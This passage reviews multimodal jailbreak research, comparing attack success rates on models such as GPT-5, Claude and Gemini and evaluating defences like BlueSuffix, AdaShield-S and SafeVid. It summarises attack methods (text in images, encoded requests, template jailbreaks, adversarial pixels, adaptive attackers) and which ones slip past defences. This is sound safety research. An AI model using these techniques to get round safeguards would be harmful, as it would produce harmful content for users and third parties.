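Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, used 363 attack scenarios written by experienced testers, each in one version with an image and one without. Panels of nine native speakers rated the answers in English and in Mexican Spanish, without knowing which model had produced them. Overall attack success rates were 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15% for GPT-5, 33% for Alibaba's Qwen Omni and 41% for Mistral's Pixtral Large. The threshold for success was low: a rating of "mildly harmful" was enough.

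Ford and colleagues compare these rates with an earlier study of the previous models and find a decline in three of the four families. But the earlier study was in English only, and the new rates include Spanish, where GPT-5 did better. In English alone, GPT-5's ASR was about 18%, close to GPT-4o's 19%. Between the two models, the English rate rose from 8% to 19% on prompts with images and fell from 30% to 18% on text. Different raters might explain some of this. Even so, the improvement on these human-written prompts was much smaller than the improvement between OpenAI's models on VLJailbreakBench's fixed cases.

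*MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest of these tests. For each of 272 harmful goals, it varies the wording, the accompanying image and whether the request appears as text or inside the picture, for 16,320 cases per model. ASRs across the 16 models ranged from 2% for GPT-5 to 78% for GLM-4.6V, a Chinese model. GPT-5 was also the judge, which is the same conflict as with Gemini in VLJailbreakBench. Its low score therefore needs confirmation from another judge, although it also did well in the other studies.

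The table shows the ASRs for three developers' models side by side. The models and scoring rules differ from row to row, so comparisons are only reliable within a row.

| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OmniSafeBench-MM*, MML attack | GPT-5: 15.3% | Claude Sonnet 4: 7.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 50.7% |
| *OpenRT*, IDEATOR run live | GPT-5.2: 31.5% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 17.0% | Gemini 3 Pro: 80.0% |
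| Ford and colleagues, human-written | GPT-5: 14.7% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 11.3% | not tested |
| *MMJailBench* | GPT-5: 2.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 9.0% | Gemini 3 Flash: 30.5% |

Google's model is well behind the other two in every row that includes it. That agrees with the January report, which put GPT-5.2 far ahead of Gemini 3 Pro but included no Claude model. The ranking is therefore better supported than any individual percentage.

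The studies seem to differ on whether images make attacks more successful. Ford and colleagues found that prompts with images succeeded slightly less often than text alone, 24% compared with 26%. *MMJailBench* found that adding an image relevant to the request raised the ASR by 8 to 13 points, while a blank or irrelevant one made little difference. But when the researchers moved the request from the text into the picture, the ASR fell from 51% to 41%. Some of Ford and colleagues' image prompts also put the request in the picture, which may explain why they found no overall increase. Images seem to help attackers most when they provide context for a written request. The choice of wording mattered more than the choice of image in every model that *MMJailBench* covered.

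### Models that remain untested

Outside researchers have since tried image-text attacks on somewhat newer systems. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) includes tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (September 2026) includes tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

None of these studies covers OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4, the leading commercial models of December 2026. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in the year, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. That would continue the improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but none of these studies has checked the claim with independent image-text tests.

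## Experiments on defences

A developer can respond to these attacks by retraining its model, but a company that builds on someone else's commercial model has no access to the weights. In *BlueSuffix*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out to protect a model that the defender can reach only through its inputs and outputs. Jiang is the last author of the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

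Zhao and colleagues criticised some earlier black-box defences for covering only images or only text, and others, which covered both, for working as detectors that block suspicious inputs. Of these detectors, JailGuard relied heavily on the target model's own safety training, and CIDER made the model worse at ordinary requests. BlueSuffix instead cleans the input, adds a hint and leaves the response to the target model.

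### How BlueSuffix works

The **image purifier** takes the user's image and returns one that looks almost the same. It targets adversarial images like UMK's, whose pixels an attacker has tuned. It uses DiffPure, an existing method based on a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The purifier first adds random noise in steps:

*xₛ = √αₛ · xₛ₋₁ + √(1 − αₛ) · ε*

Here *x₀* is the user's image, *ε* is fresh random noise and *αₛ* sets how much of the previous image is kept at step *s*. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The attacker's pattern depends on precise pixel values, so the noise tends to destroy it, while the main shapes survive. Large, legible writing would also survive, so this component can do little against images whose meaning carries the attack.

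The **text purifier** is a language model, either GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that checks whether the user's request could hide a security or ethical risk. If it finds none, it returns the text unchanged; otherwise it rewrites the request to make the risk easier for the target model to recognise and refuse. This rewriting targets disguised requests and adversarial suffixes. The step begins with detection, although Zhao and colleagues stress that BlueSuffix is not a detector. A false alarm changes the wording of a request instead of blocking it.

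The **suffix generator** is a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It writes a short suffix based on the purified text, and BlueSuffix appends the suffix to that text. The generator targets attacks that combine image and text, which two separate purifiers might miss.

Zhao and colleagues trained the generator by reinforcement learning. The generator writes a suffix, the target answers the full input, and a judge model gives a reward *R* of 1 if the answer is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. Training maximises

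*E[R(y) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)]*

where *y* is the target's answer, *π* is the generator and *π_ref* is the original GPT-2. The second term is a penalty, weighted by *β*, that grows as the generator's output drifts away from GPT-2's. It helps stop the generator from producing the same suffix every time. The training examples came from BAP, the attack by Ying and colleagues that optimises an image and rewrites the text. The requests came from MM-SafetyBench, and LLaVA was the target.

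The image influences the reward by affecting the target's answer, but the generator doesn't receive the image as input. The generator can therefore learn suffixes that work against image-text attacks in general, but it can't adapt them to a particular image. Zhao and colleagues report that the mutual information between input and answer rose from 4.37 to 4.47 when they counted the suffix as part of the input, and they call this "strong evidence" that the suffix draws on both modalities. But the rise is very weak evidence, because it is small and adding a variable to the input can never lower the true mutual information.

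The reward also gives no credit for helping with harmless requests. A suffix that made the target refuse everything would score perfectly on harmful training examples.

Suppose one user sends a photo of a bicycle and asks how to repair its chain. The image purifier returns nearly the same photo, and the text purifier finds no risk and leaves the question unchanged. The generator adds a suffix related to the question, and the target model explains the repair. Another user sends a landscape photo with an adversarial pattern and asks for help with a scam, presented as research for a novel. The image purifier removes most of the pattern. The text purifier restates the request with a warning that it may have a malicious purpose, and the suffix adds another reminder. The defence still relies on the target model to refuse, and a model with weak safety training might not.

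### Results on four models

Zhao and colleagues tested BlueSuffix on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with GPT-4o judging the answers. They first tried four attacks that each use only images or only text. They tested one, VAJM, on 40 instructions from Qi and colleagues, and the other three, including GCG, on 100 AdvBench requests. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 42.5% to 80% of the time on the open models and 2.5% to 10% of the time on Gemini. With BlueSuffix, none succeeded. But the tests were small, and zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% for 100 requests and about 7% for 40.

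BAP was harder to stop. The table gives its ASR on MM-SafetyBench, with the Gemini column using images made on LLaVA.

| Defence | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.02% | 62.26% | 58.48% | 40.98% |
| DiffPure (image only) | 32.47% | 22.83% | 25.25% | 2.73% |
| Safety prompt (text only) | 28.36% | 21.42% | 22.68% | 2.22% |
| DiffPure and safety prompt | 11.84% | 16.07% | 19.29% | 2.92% |
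| R2D2 (training) | 46.55% | 34.94% | 35.00% | not tested |
| CAT (training) | 41.85% | 40.89% | 25.89% | not tested |
| VLGuard (training) | 21.67% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| BlueSuffix | 4.65% | 9.37% | 6.78% | 0.47% |

BlueSuffix did best on every model. On Gemini, however, each of the simple defences alone stopped more than nine-tenths of the successful attacks. The large effect of cleaning only the image is surprising, since images optimised on open models usually have little effect on closed ones.

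The suffix generator was trained on the same attack and benchmark, BAP on MM-SafetyBench, so these results may overstate its performance. RedTeam-2K, a set of 2,000 harmful queries not used in training, is a fairer test.

| Model | Plain requests, no defence | Plain requests, BlueSuffix | BAP, no defence | BAP, BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 33.80% | 8.00% | 80.20% | 7.05% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.15% | 16.95% | 82.20% | 14.90% |
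| InstructBLIP | 30.05% | 10.10% | 77.05% | 9.60% |
| Gemini | 3.25% | 2.40% | 52.95% | 2.50% |

The protection carries over to new requests. With BlueSuffix in place, BAP did no better than making the request directly, and on the open models it did slightly worse. Most of the remaining failures therefore seem to come from the target's own weak safety training. Zhao and colleagues had criticised JailGuard for depending on the target's safety training in this way.

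### What each component adds

The group also measured BAP's ASR on MM-SafetyBench with some of BlueSuffix's components removed. The figures for the image purifier alone are the DiffPure results from the main comparison, because both use the same denoising model.

| Components | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Image purifier | 32.47% | 22.83% |
| Text purifier | 22.44% | 18.23% |
| Suffix generator | 22.63% | 16.70% |
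| Image and text purifiers | 18.19% | 14.94% |
| Image purifier and suffix generator | 19.77% | 14.28% |
| Text purifier and suffix generator | 15.42% | 14.11% |
| All three | 4.65% | 9.37% |

The text purifier, image purifier and suffix generator all help, and removing any one of them at least triples the attack success rate on LLaVA. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the suffix generator matters more than the image purifier, because the text purifier does better when paired with the generator. The evidence for that ranking is weak, since the difference is 3 points on LLaVA and less than 1 on MiniGPT-4.

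It's also unclear how much the reinforcement learning gained over a fixed safety prompt. With the same image purifier, the ASR on LLaVA was 11.84% with the fixed prompt and 19.77% with the trained suffix. On MiniGPT-4 the trained suffix did slightly better, with an ASR of 14.28% compared with 16.07% for the fixed prompt. Running BlueSuffix with the fixed prompt in place of the generator would test this more directly, but the ablation didn't include that.

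### Harmless requests, cost and informed attackers

To measure how the defences affect ordinary use, Zhao and colleagues gave LLaVA 500 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, a set of text instructions, each paired with a harmless image. GPT-4o judged that the model properly addressed 81.6% of them without a defence, 78.0% with BlueSuffix and 74.8% with the fixed safety prompt.

AlpacaEval is a fairly easy test for the purifiers. The text purifier is most likely to go wrong on harmless questions that sound dangerous, and AlpacaEval wasn't designed to include those. Its instructions also make sense without a picture, so the result provides little evidence about whether the image purifier removes details that a user needs, such as small print.

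The paper doesn't report running time or cost. Each request requires running the diffusion model, calling a language model and generating a suffix with GPT-2. Using GPT-4o as the text purifier means sending users' text to OpenAI. Llama avoids that and works about as well. On LLaVA, the ASR was 4.98% with Llama and 4.65% with GPT-4o. On MiniGPT-4, it was 6.16% with Llama and 9.37% with GPT-4o.

Some other defences are slow because they query the target repeatedly. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, timed several defences on MiniGPT-4, which took 173 milliseconds per token without one. A protective prompt added almost nothing. ECSO, which can replace an image with a written description, took 458 milliseconds, and JailGuard, which compares the answers to altered copies of the input, took 1,558. BlueSuffix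 queries the target only once, so it should avoid this slowdown, but its purifiers could still noticeably delay a short answer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested BlueSuffix against an attacker who knows every component of the defence. They reran BAP on inputs that BlueSuffix had already purified, then purified the results again. The ASR on LLaVA rose only from 4.65% to 5.64%. This is encouraging, but the test only reapplied one existing attack, and a more determined attacker would search for inputs that still work after purification. Zhu and colleagues let an attacker optimise images directly against their own defence, NullSteer, which steers a model's internal activations towards refusal and so needs access to the model. The ASR on MiniGPT-4 was 19.3%, compared with 13.6% when the attacker ignored the defence.

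### AdaShield-S and unfamiliar attacks

IDEATOR is more like a determined attacker, because it revises its attacks based on the target's answers. The group tested it against AdaShield-S, a defence by other researchers that adds a fixed protective prompt to the input. AdaShield-S reduced IDEATOR's ASR only from 94% to 84% on MiniGPT-4, from 82% to 73% on LLaVA and from 88% to 87% on InstructBLIP. It reduced the ASR of older attacks far more on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA.

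So the prompt could make those two models refuse, but it rarely did so for IDEATOR's cases. A protective prompt has to describe what the model should look for, and IDEATOR's natural pictures and readable sentences may not fit that description. The undefended rates on LLaVA and InstructBLIP came from cases written against MiniGPT-4, so the prompt's failure probably has little to do with IDEATOR adapting to those two models' answers.

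Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern on GPT-4o, where AdaShield-S cut the ASR of FigStep, which puts the harmful request in the picture as text, from 9.7% to 1.3%. Against MML, which encodes the request and has the model decode it, the ASR fell only from 56.6% to 37.9%. A low ASR on familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

The same caution applies to BlueSuffix, because its suffix generator was trained on one attack. IDEATOR's images contain no adversarial pattern for the image purifier to remove, and the text purifier can't detect harm that arises only from the text and image combined. BlueSuffix would probably do worse against IDEATOR than against BAP, though its suffix might still help.

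AdaShield-S also refuses many harmless requests. *DefenSee* (2025) tested it and ECSO on two models, using MM-SafetyBench for attacks and MM-Vet, a test of general ability, for harmless requests. On MiniGPT-4, AdaShield-S had an ASR of 10% and refused 19% of the harmless requests. On a LLaVA model, the figures were 0.5% and 30%. ECSO refused fewer than 4% of harmless requests on either model, but its ASRs were 43% and 35%. Reporting an ASR without a refusal rate can therefore make an overcautious defence look good.

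### Independent comparisons

Outside researchers tested BlueSuffix in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2025). They were comparing it with a defence of their own, and used Llama as the text purifier to save computation. These are their ASRs on LLaVA for the five kinds of attack in JailbreakV-28K:

| Attack | No defence | BlueSuffix |
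|---|---|---|
| Logic | 64% | 21% |
| Persuasion | 25% | 5% |
| Template | 69% | 65% |
| FigStep | 36% | 6% |
| Query-relevant images | 32% | 4% |

BlueSuffix did well against both image attacks, including FigStep, which puts the harmful request in the picture. The text components and the suffix evidently make up for some of the image purifier's limitations. But BlueSuffix barely affected template attacks, which wrap a request in ready-made jailbreak text, and Lu and colleagues found the same on the other two models they tested. They blame the text purifier, which sometimes fails to produce a suitable rewrite. Another possible reason is that the purified text often repeats the original prompt before adding its warning, so the template may reach the target model intact.

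They also found that BlueSuffix reduced usefulness more than the original paper had reported. Accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about images, fell by about 5 points on all three models. Lu and colleagues had an interest in showing their own method was better, and they judged answers with a LLaVA-based model. Even so, a 65% ASR is so far from the zeros in the original paper that BlueSuffix can't count as a general solution.

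Jia and colleagues compared 15 defences, not including BlueSuffix, and found that none was best against every attack. On GPT-4o, JailGuard, which checks the input, cut the ASR of CS-DJ from 23% to 3% but left MML's almost unchanged at 56%. CS-DJ distracts the model with a collage of images. MLLM-Protector, which checks the model's answer, cut MML's ASR to 0.3% but CS-DJ's only to 15%. Combining input and output checks therefore looks promising, though each could add false alarms.

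More recent defences are designed to intervene only when an input looks risky. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* reports that one such defence cut FigStep's ASR on the small model Qwen3-VL-2B from 28% to 10.5%, while the model's usefulness score fell only from 59.2 to 58.9. The defence also beat AdaShield and ECSO. Scalable defences remain an open problem, as the Fudan group's survey *Safety at Scale* noted.

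### SafeVid and training on video

A developer with access to the weights can change the model itself. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeVid* for models that answer questions about video. Jiang is again the last author, and the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference. The team was concerned that a model might refuse a harmful question asked alone but answer it when it came with a relevant video, because the model's safety training had used only text and still images.

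The team turned video into text because language models already reason fairly well about safety in text. They selected 12,377 videos across 30 kinds of scene. Three video models described each one, and GPT-4 merged the descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Pro then wrote questions likely to draw a bad answer. For each question, the team collected one answer from LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an open model with known safety problems, and a better one from GPT-4, which worked from the written description and a set of safety guidelines. The guidelines called for explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. The resulting dataset, SafeVid-350K, contains about 350,000 pairs of answers.

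The team trained two open models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

*−log σ( β · [ log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)) ] )*

Here *y_c* is the preferred answer, *y_r* the rejected one, *π* the model in training and *π_ref* a copy from before training. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls how far the model can move from the copy. The loss falls as the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one becomes higher under the model than under the copy.

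The team tested the models on SafeVidBench, which has 1,380 automatically written questions and 1,380 harder versions written by people. None of its videos or questions appear in the training data. The table gives safe rates, so higher is better.

| Model | Base set, before | Base set, after | Challenge set, before | Challenge set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 53.99% | 96.38% | 46.23% | 85.94% |
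| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.03% | 95.87% | 59.78% | 89.78% |

After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about 8 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the base set and about 1 point ahead on the challenge set. These gains are large, but the base questions came from much the same process as the training questions. GPT-4o judged the answers and could have favoured a style the models learned from GPT-4.

Tests on other benchmarks are a better measure of how far the training generalises. Training on video helped with still images and text, but it didn't make a weak model safe. On the challenge set of VLJailbreakBench, which uses still images, the attack success rate fell from 64% to 44% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 64% to 29% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On StrongReject, a text-only set of jailbreak questions, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's safe rate rose from 1% to only 23%.

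The effect on general ability was mixed. On MMBench-Video, LLaVA-NeXT-Video's perception score rose from 0.98 to 1.11, while its reasoning score fell from 1.14 to 0.99, a 13% drop that the team calls minor. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 3% on perception and 5% on reasoning. Both models improved on the hallucination questions, perhaps because the guidelines also told GPT-4 to stick to the description and admit uncertainty.

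Safety on the base set improved substantially with only 10% to 20% of the training pairs. Using all the pairs helped more on the challenge set and MM-SafetyBench, so a developer who tested only on simple questions could easily stop adding training data too early.
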